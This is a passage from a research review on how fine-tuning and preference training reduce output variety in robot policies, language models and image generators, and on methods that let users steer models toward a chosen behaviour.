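*MARS Policy* proposes a compromise. Most of a task offers only one sensible way to continue, and randomness there slows learning without adding any useful choice. Jia, An and colleagues therefore replace the policy's pure starting noise with a mixture:

starting point = (1 − w) × recent actions + w × noise

A small network uses the robot's current observations to set w between 0 and 1. When w is near 0, the policy mostly continues what it was doing. When w is near 1, the starting point is almost entirely random, so the policy can produce either behaviour. The number of computation steps also depends on w and ranges from one to ten.

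Training estimates where routes divide without anyone having to label those points. For each moment in the demonstrations, the computer finds the 20 moments with the most similar recent actions and measures how much their next actions differed. If they differed more than the policy's starting points do, training raises w. If the starting points are already varied enough, the other parts of the training objective tend to lower w again.

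On four real-robot tasks, each with two ways to succeed, the new policy's average success rate was about 17% higher than an ordinary flow policy's. It produced each plan in about 5 milliseconds instead of 28. Reducing the noise also helped in a simulated block-stacking task with only one strategy. After 100 passes through the data, the new policy succeeded in 98% of runs, an ordinary flow policy in 58%, and a policy without random noise in 86%.

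The new policy also used the two modes about as evenly as the flow policy, or more evenly. In one task, the robot could pick up a cup by its handle or its rim. When the researchers cut the number of demonstrations from 200 to 50, or trained for twice as long, the flow policy came to favour one grasp heavily, while the new policy kept a balance score of 0.8, where 1 means equal use. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because each policy had only ten runs. Six successes with one grasp and four with the other would give 0.8, and one run going the other way would change the score to 0.6 or 1.

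These experiments measured whether the modes survived but did not test whether they helped when conditions changed. Like any cloned policy, the new one also has no alternative route to fall back on if all the demonstrators took the same one.

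## Loss of variety in language and image models

Language and image models provide some of the evidence that robotics lacks. Researchers can sample thousands of answers from a language model without wearing out hardware. Some developers also release model versions from before and after each stage of fine-tuning, so researchers can see which stage reduced variety.

### What carries over to robots

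Developers train language models with DPO and RLHF, and the target distribution has the same form for replies as for routes round an obstacle. Image generators are even more similar to robot policies, because many of them turn random noise into a picture through the same kind of denoising steps that a diffusion policy uses to produce an action.

Modes are much vaguer in language and images than in robotics. An experimenter can count the routes round an obstacle, but nobody can list every possible story about a bear or say exactly where one story ends and a different one begins. Researchers therefore usually measure how similar the outputs are instead of counting modes. A drop in measured variety could mean that a model has lost an idea or only that it has settled into a habit of phrasing. Text and images also have no physical dynamics, so a story that blends two plots may be perfectly good,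 whereas a robot that blends two routes hits the obstacle. Finally, a person who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, but a robot may need only one route that works.

The first premise, that the model started with several modes, is easier to accept here than for robots. Olmo 3's base model, a language model trained only to continue text, learned from about six trillion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas many of the robot policies learned from a few hundred demonstrations.

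### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 saved versions of Olmo 3, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarising news, solving maths problems, programming and writing stories. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt and measured semantic diversity as the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers.

The versions belong to three lines of training. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They were trained first to imitate 2.3 million worked answers from two other language models, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but imitated answers from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage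 of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitation) | −62 | −38 | skipped |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | −4 | −23 | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity kept at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

These figures weaken the claim that preference training is the main cause of lost variety. The Think model lost most of its variety while it was being trained to imitate example answers, before preference training began. Comparing only the base and finished models would wrongly attribute that loss to preference alignment.

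These results do not rule out preference training as a cause of lost variety. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37%. It may have removed so little from Think because little variety was left. No version went directly from the base model to DPO, so the experiment can't show what DPO does to a model that still has all its variety. It also doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement, because nearly all of the Instruct preference pairs were labelled by another model or by a rule that ranks a large model's reply above a small one's.

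Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two lines to the imitation data, because two related teachers tend to give similar answers. That is plausible, but the lines also had different starting points. Instruct's supervised training began from the Think model when it had already fallen to 38% of the base model's variety, and raised that figure to 62%. Retraining on broader examples restored some of the variety that narrow examples had removed. The teachers had also been fine-tuned, which may have already narrowed their answers. If so, preference training could have contributed to the loss indirectly, through the examples.

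RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but its versions solved only 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of the variety it kept therefore consisted of wrong answers.

### Earlier evidence against RLHF

The older view, that RLHF causes the loss of variety, rests partly on experiments that started from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised version's. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Because the main comparison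 leaves out the base model, it can't show how much variety the supervised stage had already removed.

When Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, the summaries for each post became even less varied. This is surprising because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the supervised version, which produced more varied summaries. The result is another sign that real training can produce a model that differs from its target.

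Later studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, nearly the reverse of the result in the Think line. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than its target data, depending on the model and the dataset. At most, these results support the conclusion that preference training is sometimes the main cause of lost variety, and that how much it removes depends on the state of the model before that training.

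### Errors removed and good answers lost

On the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. If, for example, the average distance between answers fell by 0.20 overall and by 0.10 among correct answers, half of the drop would remain after excluding errors, and that half would be a real narrowing of good answers.

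The share that persisted was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and between 57% and 64% on maths. It was 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test.

A large share can still be a small amount in absolute terms. On the grade-school maths problems, the base model gave only 1.7 effectively different correct answers, as measured by the Vendi score. For the finished models, the figure was between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. Karouzos and colleagues compared only the final answers, not the reasoning before them, so a model could have kept several ways of reaching a solution that the score did not detect.

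Variety among correct answers is useful in maths, where a common technique is to sample many answers and take the most frequent. With 16 samples, this vote improved the base model's score on the grade-school problems by 24% and Think's by 0.4%. Think was still better with a single answer than the base model was with 16, so its gain in accuracy outweighed its loss of variety on that test. A fairer comparison is between two models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its written reasoning switched off both got about 49% right at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting improved its score by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model.

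When Think's written reasoning was switched off, its accuracy fell, by as much as 32% on some tasks, but its final answers remained about as similar to one another as before. Its narrowness therefore did not come from the habit of reasoning in writing before answering.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Quality and variety conflict most sharply in creative writing. A set of 16 stories from the base model contained effectively 6.9 different stories, while a set of 16 from either Think or Instruct contained about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept essentially all of the base model's variety, but it won about half of its comparisons, so its stories were no better than the base model's.

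Most of the loss was in meaning. The score for varied wording in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model had learned to tell similar stories in many different words, so a reader skimming for repeated phrases could easily miss the loss.

A judge who sees two stories at a time can't notice that the winner closely resembles 15 others. Fine-tuning helps a reader who wants one story, but it may not help a teacher who collects 30 stories from a class that all used the same model. Some of the base model's variety was probably rambling, but the experiment can't establish how many of the lost stories were worth reading, because fiction has no test of correctness that would identify the failures.

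Larger models may produce less varied output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned models produced less varied stories than the base models, and in most tests larger instruction-tuned models produced less varied stories than smaller ones.

### Different models, similar answers

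Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching to another language model may not give a user much more variety. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, put 100 of them to more than 70 language models, and sampled 50 answers from each model. On a scale where identical answers score 1, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and two from different companies used some of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

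Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The original study compared them only with answers to unrelated questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they would score much higher even if their ideas had nothing in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues picked out pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, the median similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore close to what different ideas would produce. This doesn't account for all of the similarity, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

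In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In data from 43 models that they shared with their critics, 90.2% of the answers used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, with the rest scattered among many less common images. These data still show a loss of variety, but with a single dominant mode and a long tail instead of two clusters. The pattern is much like that of a robot that goes left in nine runs out of ten and has several rarely used routes on the right.

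Neither study asked people for their own metaphors, and a river might well be the most common human answer too. Neither compared models before and after preference training, so they can't show whether that training caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data, or that text from one model may have ended up in another's training data. In a revised version of their paper, they acknowledge that the comparison with unrelated questions is not a matched baseline.

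### Raters who favour familiar text

Even a perfect training method would narrow a model if the judgements it learned from were biased towards the ordinary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they are. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour conventional replies over unusual ones of equal merit. The paper calls this typicality bias and models it as

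r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the reply's real worth, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives a target proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so common replies become more common and rare ones rarer. Without this bias toward familiar replies, two equally good options that start at 90/10 would stay there. With a weak bias (α = 0.1) and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1 and the split becomes 98.8/1.2. With the same α and β = 0.01, the odds are about 31 billion to 1.

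Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct. The more probable reply in a pair tended to be rated higher for overall helpfulness, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the total for the whole reply, so they should not be put straight into it, and the size of the effect is much less certain than its sign.

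It is also debatable whether this preference for predictable text is a bias. One of two equally correct replies may be clearer, and clear writing is often more predictable. Raters who choose the clearer reply are responding to something users want. The case for calling the preference a bias is strongest for jokes and stories, where predictability is less desirable.

### Asking for several answers at once

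The same paper offers a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, which the model repeats across conversations, while the most likely reply to a request for five is a varied set. The table gives the average diversity score across models, as a percentage, followed by people's ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

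| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4; 1.90 | 18.3; 2.07 | 21.9; 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2; 2.74 | 29.6; 2.76 | 34.7; 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0; 1.83 | 58.8; 2.93 | 62.5; 3.01 |

Asking for a list without probabilities produced between 59% and 89% of the improvement in the automatic score, so most of the gain did not depend on the probabilities. In people's ratings of poems and stories, a plain list made little difference, and the probabilities accounted for more of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the technique on questions with many valid answers and found that it did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

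*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, so fine-tuning had suppressed much of the missing diversity rather than erased it. This appears to conflict with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the collapse cannot be undone at inference time alone. However, the only inference-time change they focused on was switching off the written reasoning, which does not prompt a model to vary its answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity. Still, in the experiments on "Once upon a time" stories, the tuned models remained much less varied than the base models under every prompting method, including requests for several stories at once.

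The technique works because the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. Two people who each ask for a single joke will still tend to get the same one. The technique also does not transfer easily to a robot policy, which takes in camera images and returns one movement, and cannot list five routes before choosing one. Most such policies would need a separate control input to do anything similar.

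### Images that ignore the requested style

Image generators also have a recognisable sameness, which the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* calls "the Midjourney look" after a popular generator. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how preference training contributes to it. They trained FLUX, an open text-to-image model, using HPS-v2.1, a reward model that had learned from people's choices between images. Their experiment therefore tests learned human preferences on a denoising model, a combination that most of the robot experiments lacked.

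Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four properties:

- **Identity** prompts ask for portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features. The score is the average similarity between the faces.
- **Style** prompts name one of 27 schools of painting. The score estimates how much of a large collection of real paintings the images come close to, relative to what other real paintings achieve.
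- **Layout** prompts ask for a number of objects, such as three boats. The score is higher when the objects appear in different places in different images from the same prompt.
- **Tone** prompts ask for a particular brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the spread of all three.

The table compares the original model with two versions trained by forms of GRPO, with another alignment method called SRPO, and with Chen and colleagues' own method, D²-Align.

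| Property | FLUX before training | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

Both GRPO versions lost variety on all four properties, and Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style score. Most of these prompts specify the desired quality, so the benchmark measures instruction following as well as variety. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a user who asks for a Pointillist balloon and gets a glossy photograph has lost a legitimate alternative and can't recover it simply by asking for it.

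Much of the narrowing in this case came from errors in the reward model, which training exploited, rather than from people's actual preferences. Chen and colleagues show a glossy, over-rendered picture that the reward model scored highly as an example of minimalism but a human rater scored low. The GRPO versions earned the highest scores from the reward model, but when 20 people compared images from all five models on 100 ordinary prompts, they picked D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt reversed much of the narrowing, raising Flow-GRPO's style score from 0.044 to 0.133, which was still below the untrained model's.

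### Correcting the reward model's taste

D²-Align tries to remove the reward model's bias before it can influence the generator. The reward model turns the image and the prompt into two vectors (lists of numbers), and the score measures how closely they point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. Instead of hunting for the right words, they learn a vector b that shifts the prompt in a useful direction. The corrected prompt vector is

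(e − b) + ω × [(e + b) − (e − b)]

where e is the original prompt vector and ω is 1.5. Apart from some rescaling of the vectors' lengths, this comes to e + 2b. Training has two stages. The first leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts b, over 3,000 steps, to make the corrected score of the generator's own images as high as possible. The second fixes b and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

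The correction probably works partly because the corrected reward already rates the original model's images highly, so the generator gains less by drifting towards a glossy house style. The generator may also have had less time to drift, since it trained for 20 steps and the two GRPO versions trained for 300. SRPO, which also trained for 20, kept most of its variety without the correction. Steps are not equivalent across such different methods, so this comparison is only suggestive. Chen and colleagues report a better test, in which applying the same vector b to DanceGRPO also reduced the collapse.

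### More reward for the same variety

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, found a similar collapse in two versions of another image generator, Stable Diffusion. (A Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability at a single point.) They attribute the collapse both to the sharp target that a small β produces and to the KL penalty, which acts only on images that the model still produces. When a kind of image stops appearing in the training samples, those samples give the model no signal to produce it again.

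The table gives the effective number of different images, measured by the Vendi score, and then the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model here is PickScore, which was also trained on human choices.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0; 0.27 | 72.7; 0.17 |
| GRPO | 36.9; 0.59 | 36.2; 0.74 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 43.7; 0.55 | 39.1; 0.74 |
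| DRIFT | 44.9; 0.92 | 44.0; 0.91 |

GRPO halved the variety of both models, and the KL penalty restored only a little of it. DRIFT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on a cluster of similar ones, so that a few images with extreme rewards can't dominate the update. It adds random noise to the prompt's vector during training, mostly in the early denoising steps, which determine an image's overall composition. It also gives a bonus to images that differ from the others in their group, capped so that the model can't gain by producing strange or broken pictures.

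DRIFT trains on similar images to limit how sharply an update can favour one kind of image. Kong and colleagues found that a robot model learned best from its most varied rollouts, but their selection had a different purpose, which was to help the model learn more from each update. The noise helped only when the model trained with it, and adding it to a finished model's prompts brought no noticeable gain in variety.

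DRIFT mainly achieved a higher reward than GRPO with a KL penalty, with about the same variety. On the older model, its images were hardly more varied (44.9 against 43.7), but their average reward was two thirds higher. Both methods left the model with little more than half of its original variety. It is unclear how much of the lost variety was worth keeping, because the original model's images had low rewards and Liu and colleagues did not measure diversity among the good images separately.

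## Whether users can still get the behaviour they want

Measures of diversity describe what a policy does over many samples, but most users want one particular behaviour. Suppose 100 people use a robot, and 60 want behaviour A while 40 want behaviour B. A policy that always does A satisfies 60 of them. A policy that picks at random, doing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, matches the proportions of users but satisfies only 52 of them on average (60 × 0.6 = 36 who want A, plus 40 × 0.4 = 16 who want B). A policy that does what each person asks satisfies all 100.

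Random sampling lets users in the minority get the behaviour they want if they can keep trying. When the policy produces B 40% of the time, a user who wants B gets it after 2.5 attempts on average, compared with about 59 under the 98.3/1.7 split that a 60/40 preference produces at β = 0.1. Users can easily try again with a chatbot, but often can't with a robot that has already handed over the cup.

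Choice therefore depends mainly on steerability, which is how reliably an instruction, example or control input makes a policy use a chosen mode. Steering has to work for the minority's mode too. Suppose 60 of 100 users want A, 40 want B, and all of them say so. A policy that follows every request for A but only half of the requests for B satisfies 80 people. Users can still have a choice when the policy has a narrow default, and the default can even help. If only half of each group say what they want and the policy obeys them, doing A for everyone else satisfies 80 people in total, compared with 76 if it picks randomly for the rest, choosing A 60% of the time.

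### Training a language model towards one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates two kinds of narrowing. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. An assistant that suggests recipes with animal products, but switches to vegan ones when it learns that the user is vegan, has a narrow default but is still steerable.

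The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question had two reasonable answers that represented opposite ends of a cultural dimension. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, then tested each copy on questions it had not seen. To test steerability, they described one end as a principle and told the model to answer accordingly. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed such instructions for both ends.

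They used supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 after supervised training, and its last column shows them after an attempted repair. Written answers are scored from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side (for the default) or the requested side (for steerability).

| Measure | Before training | After training | After repair |
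|---|---|---|---|
| Default choice on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Questions steerable in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Questions where the model recognises both views | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default in written answers | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Steerability in written answers | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

On multiple-choice questions, the model almost always chose the trained side after training, even when the instruction named the other side. The result was about the same for questions on work and family, two topics that Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training.

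The loss is much milder when the model writes its own answer, which is how most people use one. When the model was told to argue for the opposing side, its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of the midpoint. At one point in training it chose the requested option on fewer than 1% of multiple-choice questions, yet its written answers still leaned toward the requested side. All of the training used multiple-choice questions, so the model probably learned, in part, a habit specific to that format. The format can't explain everything, because the model's default in written answers also moved a long way.

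### Whether a stronger penalty protects steerability

Supervised training involves no comparisons, so the DPO runs are more relevant to preference alignment. (Dierking and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the penalty's strength. This report converts their values so that a larger β means a stronger penalty, as elsewhere.) The default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability depended on the penalty, staying above 80% at β = 2 and falling below 25% at β = 0.05. The result at β = 2 is the clearest evidence that a model can have a very narrow default and still follow instructions to depart from it. The result at β = 0.05 is concerning because that value is within the range that Slocum and colleagues described as usual.

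In the RLHF runs, a strong penalty did not dependably preserve steerability. On multiple-choice questions, steerability again fell faster under a weaker penalty, but in written answers the pattern was nearly reversed. The final score for written answers was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001, and the decline followed the length of training more closely than the penalty. The multiple-choice figures are less reliable in these runs because many of the trained models put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters.

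Disagreement in the data didn't do much to prevent collapse either. When the labels favoured one side on 75% of the training questions and the other side on 25%, the default under the weakest penalty collapsed about as far as it did with unanimous labels (93% and 92%). The reward model had learned the majority's side as a general rule and applied it to nearly every question. With a 55/45 split, the default still reached 70%.

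Each of these deliberately severe experiments pushed a model towards one end of one value, whereas commercial training combines many aims. Dierking and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. The experiments show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but they do not measure how much steerability any released model has lost.

### Unable or unwilling

A model that ignores an instruction may be refusing it, or may no longer be able to identify which answer the instruction calls for. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues showed the trained models a description of one view and asked which of two answers expressed it. The models also failed this test on most of the questions where steering failed, so refusal explains only a small share of the loss.

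The repair trained the model on these recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides. A small number of updates brought steerability back above its original level and left the default mostly where the earlier training had put it. On multiple-choice questions, users, who can only write prompts, had almost no way to get the opposing view, but a developer could restore it by training the model further. A developer who wants a particular default could add such a step with few extra updates.

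It is less certain that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The recognition prompts are worded much like the steering prompts, so training on one may carry over to the other. The causal explanation also fits poorly with a second experiment, which used American survey questions on which two groups hold opposite majority views. On the political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% during training, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

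Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the default from collapsing. The developer chooses a mix of perspectives, q, and adds a second penalty, of strength κ, for departing from it. Each perspective's share of the target then becomes proportional to

(its usual share)^(1 − a) × (its share in q)^a, with a = κ / (κ + β)

For a usual target of 98.3/1.7 and a chosen mix of 60/40, setting both κ and β to 0.1 gives about 90/10, and raising κ to 1 gives about 68/32. In two preliminary tests, training rewarded one side of one value, and the method moved the model's default on a different value closer to the chosen mix. But a mixed default varies the behaviour without letting users choose it, so someone who wants a particular behaviour gets it only some of the time. Whether the method preserves steerability is an open question.

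### Choosing a mode on a robot

Many robot policies have no input that lets a user ask for the right-hand route. Three systems from 2026 each add one in a different way.

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, let the user draw a path on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction. A small separate model, trained on 500 recordings of a robot moving freely, turns this into a draft of the next actions. The robot's own policy then refines the draft. In the basic version, it starts its denoising from

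(1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

With γ = 0 the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and with γ = 1 the policy acts as if nobody had intervened. The value of γ rises each time the robot replans, so control gradually returns to the policy.

The experiment tested three policies that had learned from demonstrations to put a slice of bread in a pot, the left slot of a toaster or the right slot. Without steering, each policy had its own bias towards some of these destinations. With steering, the robot's next movement was in the indicated direction after 97% to 100% of interventions, depending on the policy, though this doesn't measure where the bread ended up. Average progress on the task rose from 60% to between 72% and 90% for the best policy, and from 46% to between 52% and 62% for the weakest. Users had to intervene two to five times per run on average, so steering is more like guiding the robot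 than giving it an order. Six newcomers with five minutes of instruction made about as much progress as experienced users, though they intervened more often.

In *MOSS*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) let the user choose a mode through the starting noise. They first tested whether this works in an ordinary flow policy, using a task with four routes. The noise that led to each route tended to come from a different region, but the regions overlapped heavily. When they sampled noise near the average for a chosen route, the policy took that route in only 29% to 62% of runs.

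Their remedy is to separate the regions during training. Each mode gets its own bell curve of noise, centred according to that mode's typical action. In the obstacle example, where the typical actions at the fork are −1 and +1, their settings would centre the two curves on those values, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. Fewer than one draw in 100 from the left-hand curve would then fall to the right of zero. Where both routes require the same movement, the centres come together, so the policy can learn that movement from all the demonstrations.

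In a simulated cube-pushing task, the robot took the requested side, left or right, in at least 99% of runs. Across three tasks with a real robot, it used the requested mode in 84% of runs, compared with 41% for a policy with the same network that received the mode as an ordinary input label. In two of those tasks, the labelled policy never used one of the two modes when asked. Adding a label to a policy's input therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will respond to it. The noise method also worked with unbalanced data. After training on ten demonstrations of one mode and 90 of the other, it used the rarer mode on request in more than 90% of simulated runs.

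Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, start from a sentence such as "pick the red cube first". Their system, ReStruct, represents a policy as a map of task stages plus a low-level controller that produces the movements. At run time, it works as follows:

1. A vision-language model translates the sentence into a formal rule about the order or choice of stages.
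2. The computer combines the rule with the map and deletes every path that would break it.
3. It replays stored demonstrations through the new map, discards those that no longer fit, and uses the rest to suggest actions to the controller.

The third step matters because a logically valid path can still be physically impossible. For example, a robot that grips a can from above to drop it in a bin can't then slide it onto a shelf.

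Across five preferences in simulation, the robot completed the task in the requested way in 70.9% of runs. On real hardware, it did so in 92.5%. π0.5, which received the preference as part of its prompt, averaged about 34% in the same simulated tests. When it failed, it had often completed the task but not in the requested way. Under one preference about stacking cubes, for example, it stacked them in 86% of runs but in the requested way in only 37.5%.

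| System | What the user gives | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| RoboPrompt | A drawn path, a point or a direction | A policy that can finish the task after the intervention |
| MOSS | The name of a mode | Demonstrations of that mode, labelled before training |
| ReStruct | A sentence | Demonstrations of every part of the requested behaviour |

MOSS depends most directly on the policy retaining the mode, because it controls the robot only through the starting noise. If later fine-tuning taught the network to turn right-hand noise into left-hand actions, asking for the right would no longer work. ReStruct can combine familiar parts in a new way, such as putting a red can in a blue bowl, but it cannot supply a part that nobody demonstrated. It does keep a sample of the demonstrations outside the network, so changing the network's weights would not delete that record of alternatives.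 RoboPrompt assumes the least about what the policy retains, because its draft can take the robot somewhere the policy would rarely go. But once control returns to the policy, a robot that no longer uses the pot may head back to the toaster.

All of these policies were trained by imitation learning, without preference fine-tuning. The results show that developers can build a robot whose modes people can select, but not whether people would keep that control after preference training. A simple test with MOSS would be to fine-tune the policy on comparisons that favour the left, then ask it to go right.

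### Preferences as settings

Most preference training collects judgements of which behaviour is better and turns them into one reward. In *AlignDiff*, an early alternative, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of videos of simulated walking robots and asked which robot was faster, took longer strides or looked more human. A model learned from the answers to score each attribute from 0 to 1. A diffusion model then learned to plan movements for any combination of scores, so a user can ask for a speed of 0.9 and leave everything else open.

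Two people who disagree about which walk is better may still agree about which is faster, so their disagreement need not suppress either walk. To check that the settings worked, the researchers showed people shuffled videos of the robot displaying an attribute at three levels and asked them to put the videos in order. They ordered the videos correctly in 85% of cases when the system had learned from human judgements. The best of the other methods reached 25%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing.

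The drawback is that developers must choose the attributes in advance. A speed setting would let one patient have a fast handover and another a slow one, but it wouldn't help someone who cares which side the robot approaches from.

### Preferences that add behaviour

Preference training can also lead a policy to do things it did not do before. Rho and colleagues designed their method, PrefPI, for this purpose. In each round, the robot performs the task several dozen times and the user picks out the rollouts they like best. The policy then trains in two versions, one on the chosen rollouts and one on all the successful rollouts so far. To act, it takes the difference between the two versions and exaggerates it:

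movement = general version + w × (preferred version − general version)

With w = 1, the robot would imitate the chosen rollouts. Rho and colleagues set w to 5 for their large models. If the general version lifts an object to heights centred on 10 cm and the preferred version to heights centred on 11 cm, with the same spread, the ideal result with w = 5 is centred on 15 cm. Some rollouts in the next round are therefore higher than any the user has seen, and the user can choose among those.

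After three rounds of 50 rollouts, a real robot arm carried a cube at a height of 19.8 cm, up from 10.7 cm, which was enough to clear an obstacle. Training on other preferences cut the average task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds and made the robot throw the cube 4.5 times as far. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, the paths before and after training hardly overlapped. Stronger steering in simulation lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points, and in one lifting task success fell to about 30%.

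In three such tests with the same amount of feedback, noise steering barely changed the robot's behaviour, as expected, since it can only choose among actions the policy already produces. DPO moved the robot in the right direction, but less far than PrefPI. FDPP, which Chen and colleagues used to keep a robot out of a forbidden corner, went further than PrefPI in one test and did worse in the other two.

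So preferences can extend a policy's range, but the feedback behind these results was more consistent than a person's choices would be. It followed a single fixed criterion, which in the simulated tests of large models was a measured score such as the height of a bowl. The new behaviour could also be reached gradually from the old, since a robot can go from 10 cm to 20 cm through every height in between. A robot that always passes an obstacle on the left can't shift gradually to the right-hand route, because the paths in between fail.

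It is also unclear whether the robot gained a new behaviour or replaced an old one. The general version still trains on earlier successes, so turning the exaggeration off might bring back the low lift. The published results measure progress towards the preferred behaviour and do not test this.

Variety may be worth keeping even when nobody wants it yet. Rho and colleagues trained two starting policies on demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for one policy and from 14 to 16 cm for the other. After the same kind of preference training, the more varied policy reached about 24 cm and succeeded in more than 85% of runs, while the less varied one reached about 20 cm and succeeded in about half. If this holds more widely, a first round of fine-tuning that reduces a policy's variety would make the policy harder for later users to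 adapt.

### Users who do not ask

Steering helps only users who know they can ask for another behaviour. A patient who has only ever had the fast handover may assume that the robot has no other. Random variation can teach users that both behaviours exist by showing them both, but listing the options is simpler. A chatbot can be prompted to offer several answers at once, as in *Verbalized Sampling*, and a robot could display its possible routes on a screen before it moves.

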